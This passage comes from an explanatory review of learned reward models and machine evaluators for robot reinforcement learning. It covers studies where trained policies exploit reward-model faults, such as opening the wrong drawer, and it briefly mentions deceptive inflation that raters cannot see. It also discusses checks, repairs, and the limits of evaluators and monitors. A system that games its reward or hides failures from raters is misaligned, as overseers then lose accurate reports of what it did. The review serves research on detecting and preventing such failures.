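The researchers also changed the instruction and had Robometer score the same videos again. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every score fell close to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). The scores reflected whether the task was opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named.

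A person watching these videos would notice the wrong drawer opening, so *CriticHack* shows a failure of the reward model, not the rater. In their survey, Liang and colleagues point out that an evaluator can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover. To reject the wrong object, it needs examples of that mistake or a reliable way to connect the instruction's words to things in the scene.

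### Which behaviour grows

Training doubled down on the wrong drawer even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher. To explain this, *CriticHack* uses a known result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let p₀(E) be the probability of episode E before training, p(E) its probability afterwards and r(E) its reward. Training maximises

average reward − β × sum, over every episode, of p(E) × ln(p(E) / p₀(E))

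The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its start and is zero if nothing has changed. A smaller β lets the policy move further to increase the reward.

At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from episode B to episode A can't bring any further gain. The shift changes the reward by r(A) − r(B), and it changes the penalty by

β × [ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) − ln(p(B) / p₀(B))]

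These two amounts must be equal for every pair of episodes. Solving for p gives

p(E) = p₀(E) × exp(r(E)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An episode's new probability is thus proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

In the drawer task, about 17 per cent of the starting policy's attempts were successes, 14 per cent were wrong-object failures and 69 per cent were other failures. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. Its overall average of 0.32 implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. The calculation below assumes that every attempt receives its group's average score and that β is 0.5.

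| | Before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Before × exp | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 48% |

Under gentle training, a group of outcomes becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the overall average. Successes and wrong-object failures both score well above that average, so both become more common, while the other failures become less common. A fault can therefore spread even when the reward ranks successes first.

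The same rule suggests that this fault could fade as the robot improves. Suppose the scores stay the same but the robot now succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails in each of the two ways 5 per cent of the time. The average score is then 0.616, just above the 0.61 for wrong-object failures, so further training reduces these failures, but only from 5 to 4.9 per cent at β = 0.5.

The outlook is worse if the reward model scores the fault higher than success. This happened in *CriticHack* with a second starting policy, on a different arrangement of the drawers. Robometer's scores averaged 0.63 for that policy's successes, 0.70 for its wrong-object failures and about 0.13 for its other failures. Applying the rule to these averages with smaller and smaller values of β gives a simple illustration of overoptimisation.

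| | Success | Wrong object | Other failure | Average predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 17% | 60% | 0.34 |
| β = 0.5 | 36% | 30% | 34% | 0.48 |
| β = 0.2 | 44% | 46% | 9% | 0.62 |
| β = 0.05 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.68 |
| β = 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0.70 |

The predicted reward rises in every row. Success nearly doubles by the third row but then collapses, so an engineer who stopped at the third row would report only the improvement.

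The actual training runs from this starting policy had much milder effects, raising success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. But the collapse did occur in a restricted version of the task. The policy turns random noise into movements, and in this version it stayed frozen while training chose only among 24 fixed noise patterns. In the two runs with one of the training algorithms, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

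The rule is exact only for the penalised objective. Ordinary training also creates behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which no reweighting of old episodes can predict. The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. From the first starting policy, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over all eight Robometer runs. With another reward, it predicted a 27.7-point increase in success, and the robot gained 15.5.

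### Predictions made before training

The researchers tested their explanation on a second task, since an explanation is more convincing if it predicts new results than if it only fits past ones. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, next to a decoy cube it was supposed to leave alone. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, whatever its colour, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of wrong and correct stacks, not between those of wrong stacks and all attempts.

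When the decoy was a slightly different red, Robometer scored stacks higher if they were made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. The researchers made three predictions before training.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, similar red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Similar red decoy first, target second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
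| Target first, training with both similar red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three came true. The first two rows are the most striking because they differ only in which cube was where. Success rose to 88 per cent in the second arrangement, and an engineer who tested only that arrangement would have concluded that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

Before any training, engineers can check whether a reward model is likely to increase wrong-object failures. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score it with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training will probably increase them. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and it correctly predicted the result in all nine studies in *CriticHack*.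 The researchers made seven of those nine predictions before training.

On a physical robot, people can label the trials by watching the videos. In the starting policy's 120 trials, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34), and the average across all trials was 0.10. The check would therefore have given a clear warning on real video too.

It can catch a failure only if someone has thought to label that type and the starting policy already produces it often enough to score. It would miss a fault like the stopped car on the slip road, which appeared only in larger networks.

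### Repairing the reward

Gentler training did not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures increased at every stage the researchers measured. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made things worse, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

The repair that worked changes the frames Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the system copies the scene, puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, and renders the eight frames again. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut, so there is no apparent progress to reward.

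On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61. With these scores, the reweighting rule at β = 0.5 gives about 32 per cent successes and 11 per cent wrong-object failures. In training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true outcome. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, against 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

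Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training on a cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair needs no human labels, but it does need a simulator that can move objects back. Resetting other objects removes undeserved credit for moving them, but it also hides any damage to them, a drawback the drawer task did not test. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new frames will show the glass standing upright, and the reward model can't penalise the accident.

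### Fresh ratings

Since a person can see that the wrong drawer is open, an alternative is to keep collecting ratings as the robot changes. Overoptimisation makes this fault more common, so examples of it become easier to collect. Raters would find about 42 wrong-object failures in 300 attempts by the starting policy, compared with about 75 in 300 attempts by the policy trained on Robometer. The reward model could learn from each of these failures.

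In a small test of this kind in *CriticHack*, the researchers fitted a separate success detector to 384 labelled attempts, some of them by policies that had already trained on a learned reward, and multiplied its output by Robometer's. Training the second starting policy on the product raised success by 15.5 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could have labelled the attempts from video.

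In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues also found that agents exploited the reward model persistently only when it was frozen. When ratings continued throughout training, performance sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels were noisy. New labels on the faulty behaviour then corrected the reward. Most of these labels came from a program with access to the game's score.

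There is clearer evidence for language models on how much repetition helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, each with new comparisons of the current model's answers, judged by a larger reward model instead of human raters. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods it decreased less after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth with every method tested.

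Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds. This fits the HalfCheetah experiment, where the reward model had too few examples of poor running. A robot laboratory would therefore benefit from keeping its old ratings of clumsy attempts. It may also need to keep the old policy, because starting each round from the original language model was reliable, while continuing from a later version often failed to undo early overoptimisation.

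Fresh comparisons can also repair a reward that an engineer wrote by hand. In the method of Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, raters compare the current policy with a safe reference policy, and a network learns a correction to add to the original reward:

new reward = hand-written reward + correction

If the hand-written reward is higher for the stopped car but raters prefer a car that merges, the method could raise the reward for merging or lower the reward for stopping. It is designed to favour lowering the reward for stopping, because most harmful mistakes in hand-written rewards are overestimates. It is also designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already agrees with the raters. Again with simulated raters, the method did as well as or better than the alternatives on the tasks that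 Pan and colleagues devised, usually with far fewer comparisons.

Even a repaired reward reflects only the behaviour that raters have compared, so a policy that trains on it for much longer could still find new faults in it. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that the harder a policy optimises against a reward model, the more accurate the model needs to be.

Repeated rating doesn't help with faults that the rater can't see. Raters who approve of a napkin with a hidden tear in the first round will approve of it in the fifth, so more rounds can reinforce deceptive inflation while removing visible errors such as the wrong drawer. Each success label also carries less information as the robot improves, which makes rating less efficient.

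### What raters expect of the robot

Raters can also give misleading ratings when they see everything in a clip but misjudge what the robot can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for an excellent driver but much worse for a poor one. A rater who sees the car arrive by each road has to guess how well it would drive on another day.

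Dandekar and colleagues extend the regret reading of human choices, in which raters compare an action with the best one available, by replacing the best possible continuation with the one the rater expects from this agent. To test whether expectations matter, they recruited 259 people to compare videos of simulated driving. Some first watched the car drive well and overtake safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

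People who had seen the crash chose the careful clip more often than people who had seen the good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no introductory video. The analysis covered the 138 participants left after attention checks and some random removal to equalize the groups, and it included only their extremely confident answers. This is reasonable evidence that expectations affect ratings, but weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary work.

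The researchers tested the consequences with simulated raters and an agent on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. When the agent always moved as intended, its average return was 7.9 with raters who knew this and 3.5 with raters who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves really were random, its average return was −7.4 with raters who knew this and −8.5 with raters who thought it always moved as intended. Accurate beliefs worked best except when 10 per cent of the agent's moves were random, in which case it did better with raters who thought it was flawless.

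Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let δ be the largest error in the rater's estimate of what an action is worth, and let each step count γ times as much as the step before. Then the trained policy's return falls short of the best these comparisons could have produced by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 points, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. It also assumes that raters never make random mistakes and that the policy follows their choices exactly.

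A rater's beliefs about a robot go out of date as the robot improves. Suppose carrying a glass quickly earns 1 point and breaking it loses 10. Quick carrying is worthwhile if the robot breaks fewer than one glass in ten. A rater who remembers last month's robot, which broke one in five, will mark down a quick carry as reckless. If the robot now breaks only one in fifty, quick carrying gains 0.8 points on average, but the rater's outdated caution trains the robot to stop doing it.

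Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the robot's known limits and regularly showing them recordings of the latest policy. This should help when raters can see the whole result, but it could backfire when part of the result is hidden, because raters who have just watched an impressive robot may be more willing to assume that an apparent grasp is real.

### Robots more skilled than their raters

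People can train agents that outperform them. In the simulated house described earlier, an agent trained on people's marks became better than human players at building towers. Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman scores on Pong and the racing game Enduro. In Enduro, the reward model trained on human choices also matched the true score well, especially over long stretches of play. But much of the evidence for both games comes from simulated raters, and in Pong human ratings worked clearly less well than simulated ones.

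These tasks are easy to rate because even someone who couldn't do them can see that a tower is taller or a car has been overtaken. Judging a method is harder than judging a result. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to explore for a long time before it scores, the human rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. Ibarz and colleagues found that these preferences created "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating a fruitless movement because it had earned approval there.

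A skilled robot could suffer from the opposite mistake. Suppose it learns to straighten a shirt by flicking it into the air, which looks careless halfway through but produces a better fold. A rater who sees the finished shirt will probably approve, but one who sees only a two-second clip of the flick may not. Raters who disapprove of the flick would do so in every new round of ratings, and the robot would go back to the slower method they recognise.

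## Machine evaluators in place of human raters

A robot needs new ratings as its behaviour changes, and for every task it learns. A person can supply them for one short task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open a drawer while a person labelled each attempt. Training ran for 6,000 steps, with up to 70 steps per attempt, so the person could have given as few as 86 labels.

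Human raters are too slow when the learner needs scores during the attempt as well as at the end. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained a simulated robot for about 768,000 steps and used a network to score every tenth step. A person taking three to five seconds per score would need 64 to 107 hours to give those 77,000 scores. The network takes about a third of a second per score, and it can score another task without new raters.

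A machine evaluator is a reward model built on a pretrained vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. It takes video of an attempt and the written instruction, and returns a score. It can score tasks that nobody has rated, but the quality of those scores depends heavily on its training data.

### Where the training signal comes from

Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, and the easiest way to label them is by elapsed time, since nobody has to watch them. If a recording has T frames, frame t gets a progress score of t/T. Wu and colleagues take 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and label them 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. But in a 20-second recording of a cup going onto a shelf, the frame at 10 seconds gets 0.5 whether the gripper is already holding the cup or still reaching for it. The labels also never go down, so an evaluator trained on them can't learn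 what a setback looks like.

Developers therefore make examples of failure from the successful videos. They pair a video with the wrong instruction, cut it short or play part of it backwards. From each method, the evaluator learns something narrower than real failure. In their survey, Liang and colleagues point out that an evaluator trained on rewound videos learns to mark down reversed motion, whereas an object dropped in a real failure falls in ordinary forward motion.

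The other two sources are grades for finished attempts and comparisons between attempts. RoboReward relies mainly on grades. Robometer, the evaluator from the wrong-drawer experiment, uses both elapsed time and comparisons.

### RoboReward: a grade for the finished attempt

RoboReward watches a whole attempt and gives it a grade from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Lee and colleagues chose grades after a test on three simulated tasks. Robots trained on a network's five-level grades learned almost as fast as robots trained on the true reward, while a network that gave only success or failure did clearly worse. They built the training set in four steps:

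1. They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, and graded them all 5. They also converted *RoboArena*'s human scores into grades.
2. A vision-language model described each successful video, and a language model wrote other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for cleaning the pot.
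3. They cut successful videos short, so that the robot stopped before finishing.
4. Another check by a vision-language model threw out examples whose instruction made no sense or whose grade did not fit the video.

The RoboReward training set contains 45,072 examples. On a separate test set verified by people, the larger of the two RoboReward models missed the correct grade by 0.67 on average, the smallest error among 22 models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, missed by 0.91.

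Training the smaller model without manufactured failures raised its error from 0.85 to 1.45. On the *RoboArena* videos, where the failures are real, the error hardly changed (0.81 with manufactured failures in training and 0.80 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that *RoboArena*, with its single type of robot, covers too few situations. That may be right, but the rest of the test set consists of demonstrations altered in the same ways as the training data, so the increase in error doesn't show that manufactured failures help an evaluator recognise real ones.

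The researchers then used the larger model to train a physical arm on two tasks it had not seen.

| Reward used in training | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human success labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was far more useful than the Google model, but human labels worked best, even though the person gave only a yes or a no. Out of 20 trials for each figure, RoboReward led to 10 successes on the first task and 16 on the second, compared with 15 and 18 for human labels. The difference on the second task could easily be chance, and the difference on the first isn't conclusive either.

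### Robometer: learning from comparisons

A failed attempt has no obvious progress score. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again, someone could reasonably call the task 20 or 60 per cent done. Judging that a successful demonstration was better is much easier. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses such comparisons to train on failures that nobody had scored. Its dataset has more than a million episodes from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

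Each training example contains an instruction and two videos. Robometer learns to predict the progress at every frame of the first video, whether the task is complete at that frame, and which video does the task better. Both videos have eight frames, so their length gives nothing away. Demonstrations get the usual t/T labels. Unscored failures get no progress label at all and contribute only through comparisons. The pairs come from three sources:

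- Two attempts at the same task, one better than the other, such as a demonstration and a failure.
- Videos of two different tasks. The one that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress of zero throughout.
- The same video played forwards and partly rewound, with progress labels that fall during the rewound part.

To find out what the comparisons added, the researchers trained versions without them and tested each on robots and scenes that were not in the training data. They measured how closely the scores on successful videos followed elapsed time, and how well final scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts. The ranking measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

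| Training data | Agreement with elapsed time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With failed attempts added as well | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.31 means that about 65 per cent of pairs are in the right order, and a score of 0.64 means that 82 per cent are. The first measure barely reflects this large improvement.

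On a physical arm, training with Robometer raised success at putting a bowl on a table from 20 to 85 per cent in about 45 minutes. The smaller RoboReward model reached 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 per cent, while RoboReward left it at 20. RoboReward often gave top marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, and these marks ended the attempt too soon. The comparison was somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because it was designed to grade finished attempts and here it had to detect when an attempt was finished.

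Robometer has a similar weakness, as the wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack* show. An evaluator trained on pairs of videos from different tasks can learn to distinguish opening a drawer from lifting a cup without learning to distinguish two drawers in the same cabinet.

Wu and colleagues compared several evaluators in a simulator, using the same starting policy and training method for each. The policy's success rate rose from 55.6 per cent to 57.4 with Robometer, 58.9 with their own evaluator and 60.7 with a reward based on the simulator's internal state, but fell to 53.4 with RoboReward. The ranking is uncertain because they trained only one policy per reward and results varied by one to three points between evaluation runs. Each of the three groups that developed an evaluator also found its own to be the best.

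### Where evaluators and raters disagree

Tian and colleagues tested three earlier evaluators against *RoboArena*'s human ratings. ReWiND is trained to predict elapsed time in demonstrations and to give artificially altered ones a score of zero. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-5, to analyse and score the frames. Dopamine is a vision-language model trained further on progress labels. The researchers added up each evaluator's scores over an attempt, then measured how often the totals ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the raters did, where guessing would give 0.5.

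Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low or middle 0.6s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. The evaluators were mostly too lenient, giving credit for visible progress and overlooking spills, collisions and poor grasps.

The researchers then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Video of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, where failures such as a missed grasp are usually obvious. Accuracy on tool use and pouring improved, by about 10 per cent, only when the examples also included a score for every moment.

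Those scores came from GVL rather than a person. GVL scored each pair of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the rater's choice, then used the worse attempt's scores as the example. The descriptions of failures came from raters' comments on the same tasks the researchers were testing, so the gains show that examples help with familiar kinds of failure but are weaker evidence that they help with new ones.

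### The argument for collecting failures

Tian and colleagues conclude that robotics needs far more recordings of bad behaviour. A language model can produce thousands of bad answers in parallel for people to judge directly, but a robot's motor commands mean little to a rater until a machine has carried them out. The researchers mainly want laboratories to keep the failures that already happen in testing and daily use, and to label and share them in a common format, rather than to cause accidents. They also call for better synthetic failures, more multi-site testing like *RoboArena*'s, and benchmarks in which people score every moment of an attempt.

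Robometer's results support them, since adding failed attempts raised its ranking score from 0.54 to 0.64. That is stronger evidence than the prompting experiment because the failures were used in training. RoboReward's results suggest that variety matters too, because real failures from one type of robot did little to improve its accuracy on other types.

Tian and colleagues answer four opposing views:

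- *Vision-language models have already seen plenty of failures on the internet.* They reply that this footage rarely shows which robot behaviour people would mark down, or by how much.
- *Evaluators should report their own uncertainty, which would be cheaper than collecting failures.* They reply that without failures, nobody can measure how often an evaluator wrongly approves one.
- *Engineers should write formal task checks instead.* They reply that such checks have been hard to extend to open-ended settings, and could work alongside learned rewards.
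- *The evaluators' real problem is missing information, such as force, touch and sound.* They reply that people judge these attempts accurately without such signals, so missing information cannot fully explain the errors.

The last reply depends on what counts as an accurate judgement. The test used the judgements of *RoboArena*'s raters as the correct answers, so those raters were accurate by definition.

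### Final scores and running scores

The survey by Liang and colleagues, published in November 2026, includes a benchmark that separates what happened from what a camera shows. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras on each attempt. Annotators marked each moment when the robot completed part of the task, failed at it or undid it. A program turned these marks into a score for the state of the task over time, so a book placed on a shelf counts only while it stays there. The annotators also labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task.

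The researchers ran 27 evaluators on these videos, including RoboReward, Robometer and recent general-purpose models. Final scores were often good. The attempt to which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score for each task was the most complete one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random pick. Every attempt in the tenth that Robometer scored highest was fully complete, compared with 93 per cent for RoboReward's top tenth and 47 per cent for a random selection.

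These results are more encouraging than those of Tian and colleagues, partly because the models are newer and perhaps also because the method is different. Adding up scores over an attempt rewards a robot for early progress even if it later spoils the result, whereas a final score can depend on the result alone.

Not every evaluator was reliable. The researchers looked at 34 failed attempts in which the robot either went through the right motions without effect or broke the instruction, for instance by using the wrong destination. Robometer gave 9 per cent of these attempts a final score as high as the typical completed attempt's, while another evaluator, VLAC-8B, did so for 72 per cent.

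Scores during the attempt were much less accurate. Sampling the state of the task once per second showed 17,381 changes, of which 1,702 were setbacks. RoboReward detected 4 per cent of the setbacks. Robometer detected 26 per cent, but only 18 per cent of the setbacks it reported were real. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two neighbouring images, it detected 36 per cent of setbacks, and about a third of those it reported were real. When it scored the whole video at once, it detected 24 per cent, and about three quarters of those it reported were real.

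Evaluators detected dropped objects more readily than objects put in the wrong place. A falling cup looks like a setback, but a cup placed neatly on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. Evaluators could miss even dramatic setbacks. In one attempt at putting books back, the robot knocked over the whole shelf. Scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted fell almost to zero, but scores from two ended higher than before the shelf fell.

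### Why a clock gets a perfect score

The usual measure of progress scores is value-order correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. It measures how closely an evaluator's scores for a successful video rise in a straight line with time. Liang and colleagues included a "clock" that ignores the video's content and returns elapsed time as a fraction of the video's length, t/T. Its scores form a straight line by construction, so its correlation is exactly 1, higher than that of any real evaluator.

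An honest evaluator can do worse. Suppose a robot takes four seconds to put a block in a box and drops the block on the way.

| Second | What happens | Clock | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches for the block | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Holds the block | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Drops it | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | Puts it in the box | 1.00 | 1 |
| Correlation with time | | 1.00 | 0.67 |

An evaluator that followed events perfectly would score 0.67 on this measure, lower than a clock that outputs only the fraction of time elapsed, t/T. Yet the clock can't rank two finished attempts, because it gives both a 1, and its output never falls after a setback. Many evaluators were trained on t/T as labels, so the measure also rewards them for reproducing those labels. This is why Robometer's score barely changed when it got much better at ranking attempts.

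Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in real evaluators. For nearly two thirds of them, scores on most attempts that had setbacks or ended incomplete followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

### When the camera misses the important part

Liang and colleagues tested how missing evidence affects evaluators by giving them a good view and a poorer view of the same attempt. The task state was identical, so only the camera could explain a difference. Of the 26 evaluators, 24 did worse with the poorer view on a combined measure of how well they recognise progress and setbacks.

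A few videos did not show the task at all. The sensible answer for these is that the view is insufficient, but no evaluator in the study could give that answer. Six of the seven general-purpose models labelled between 55 and 99 per cent of neighbouring image pairs from these videos as progress. A reward model like this would reward a robot for working out of view.

The result is partly due to the test, because the prompt for comparing images allowed only two answers, progress or setback. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant on the empty views, which is much closer to an answer of "unknown". So the study shows that today's evaluators have no way to report a missing view, but not that the underlying models could never recognise one.

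Extra camera views helped the evaluators designed to use them. Five of these evaluators did better with a poor main view plus two others than with a good view alone. But their answers still changed depending on which camera the researchers entered as the main one, so adding cameras doesn't entirely remove the effect of camera choice.

### What to test an evaluator against

Suppose a robot folds 100 napkins and tears ten of them on the underside. Raters looking from above approve all 100. An evaluator that also approves all 100 agrees with the raters every time. Another evaluator detects the ten tears from the force on the gripper and rejects those napkins, so it agrees with the raters only 90 per cent of the time. Developers who chose the evaluator that best matched human ratings would choose the first, even though it missed all ten tears that the second detected.

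Testing a machine evaluator against human ratings can show where it does worse than people, but it can't reveal what people miss. When the evaluator is right and the raters are wrong, the disagreement counts as the evaluator's error. Finding mistakes that both make requires a separate record of what physically happened.

| Correct answers come from | What the test can reveal | What stays hidden |
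|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Mistakes that raters would not make | Anything the raters missed |
| Physical state, labelled from several cameras | Mistakes caused by one camera's view | Anything no camera showed |
| Simulator state | Mistakes about anything the simulator tracks and the check uses | Anything the simulator leaves out or the check ignores |

The survey's benchmark belongs in the middle row. Its annotators labelled the state from whichever views showed it and left an effect unresolved if no view did. The benchmark can therefore detect when an evaluator relies on a badly placed camera, but not when it misses damage that no view shows, such as a bruise inside a peach.

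Simulator state can reveal failures without a human observer. In Bedi's study of silent failures, the simulator recorded each peg's final position, which showed that 159 of the 500 insertions the robot had logged as successes had failed. Wu and colleagues also checked their evaluator against simulator signals. Its progress scores reached 0.87 on the starting policy's attempts and 0.95 on a trained policy's, on the measure of separation used in *CriticHack*, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

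However, somebody has to write the check that turns simulator state into a verdict, and these checks contain mistakes. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 142 tasks from three popular robot benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with the code of its check, predicted a situation where the two would conflict, and built that situation in the simulator. A separate vision-language model, which never saw the code, then judged pictures of the scene from several angles.

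They found 61 faults in 49 tasks. Forty let an incomplete attempt pass, and 21 caused a valid one to fail. In one task, a robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The check passed the attempt while the gripper was still holding the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand, because the code tested the command to open the gripper, not the fingers themselves. Correcting the faults changed the verdicts on up to 9.1 per cent of a policy's attempts.

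In that case, the simulator already tracked the force between the fingers and the mouse, and the corrected check uses it. However, the audit counted a fault only if the pictures clearly showed one, so it would miss a check that ignores damage the pictures don't show.

### Does missing information explain the errors?

Tian and colleagues are right about the mistakes they illustrate. When a lid hits a bowl or nuts land beside a plate, the video shows it, so an evaluator that still raises its score had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. The survey's results support them. On its combined measure, where a perfect evaluator would score 1, Robometer scored 0.58 when the camera showed everything necessary and 0.53 when the views were poorer, so most of the shortfall remained even with good views.

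Their reply is weaker as a general claim. The test could count only disagreements with raters, so it could not detect faults that both raters and evaluators missed. The finding that people judged accurately without force or touch therefore doesn't apply to damage that only force or touch would reveal. Some of the disagreements could also have arisen because *RoboArena*'s raters were in the room with the robot, while the evaluators had only the recording.

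More failure data and better sensors solve different problems. An evaluator can learn to mark down spills from recordings of spilled nuts, but recordings of torn napkins won't help if the tear is out of view and the rater has labelled them all as successes. To measure how much each problem matters, researchers could have people and machine evaluators judge the same simulated episodes from the same video, then compare both sets of judgments with the simulator's record. Mistakes made only by the machine evaluators would point to poor training, and mistakes made by both would point mainly to missing information.

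### What current evaluators can be used for

Machine evaluators are safest for choosing the better of several finished attempts or filtering recordings for training, because the best evaluators usually put whole attempts in the right order. Wu and colleagues scored 60 attempts at each of four physical tasks and trained the robot mainly on the best. Success rates rose on all four tasks, for instance from 43 to 55 per cent at stacking a can on a cube. But when they used the original vision-language model as the evaluator, without their additional training, success at opening a drawer fell from 47 to 18 per cent.

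RoboReward's results show that a grade at the end of each attempt can also train a robot on short tasks. Overoptimisation is a greater risk here, so people should check the trained robot for failures that resemble success, such as the right action on the wrong object.

Rewarding a robot moment by moment is harder to justify. Liang and colleagues conclude that no evaluator they tested is ready for this use yet, because it requires scores that fall when the robot undoes its work or breaks the instruction. They conclude the same about monitoring a robot while it works. Still, Robometer's running scores produced large improvements on a few short tasks, so an evaluator can be useful without catching every setback.

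Safety monitoring would require even more of machine evaluators. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train Robometer to predict dangerous situations. They add that it may miss rare kinds of failure and may not detect problems with force or grip until they are visible. Detection at that point may be too late to prevent damage.

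## Giving human raters more to judge with

A force sensor in a robot's wrist can register a crushing grip before any camera shows the damage. A laboratory can show raters that reading alongside the video. It can also show them what happened later, let them take over the controls, or leave part of the checking to a written rule or another model. Which of these helps depends on whether the error came from the rater misjudging the episode, a gap in the rated episodes, or the reward model generalizing incorrectly from the ratings.

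### More views and sensors

Extra cameras and sensors help raters avoid misjudgements. For *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), which covers 100 real tasks, annotators watched video from the robot's head camera and could check the wrist camera to judge where things were. Annotators for *MAIA* (2026) had video synchronised with force readings at 120 per second. They marked every frame as normal or anomalous, and several people cross-checked the labels. If the camera records 30 frames a second, each frame comes with four force readings, so a knock too brief to see may still appear as a spike in the force data.

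Marking frames also records faults that a success label would miss. *RoboVAD* (2026) describes a collection of 1,078 robot recordings from two cameras and notes that a robot can still reach its goal in an episode with several anomalies.

A force trace can also show the rater where to look. Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen for twenty minutes and the trace has six spikes. Watching the five seconds around each spike at quarter speed takes two minutes, slightly less time than watching the whole session at eight times normal speed. The rater would probably notice a plate hitting the tap, but would miss a dirty plate placed gently in the cupboard.

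More sensors do not always help. When Bedi added force data to the joint speeds in the simulated study of false successes, detection did not measurably improve. Nearly all the failures in that study were misplaced cubes and badly seated pegs, so the result is weak evidence about detecting cracks or bruises. A better test would have people label the same episodes with and without the force trace, then inspect the objects to see which labels were right.

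### A few thorough inspections

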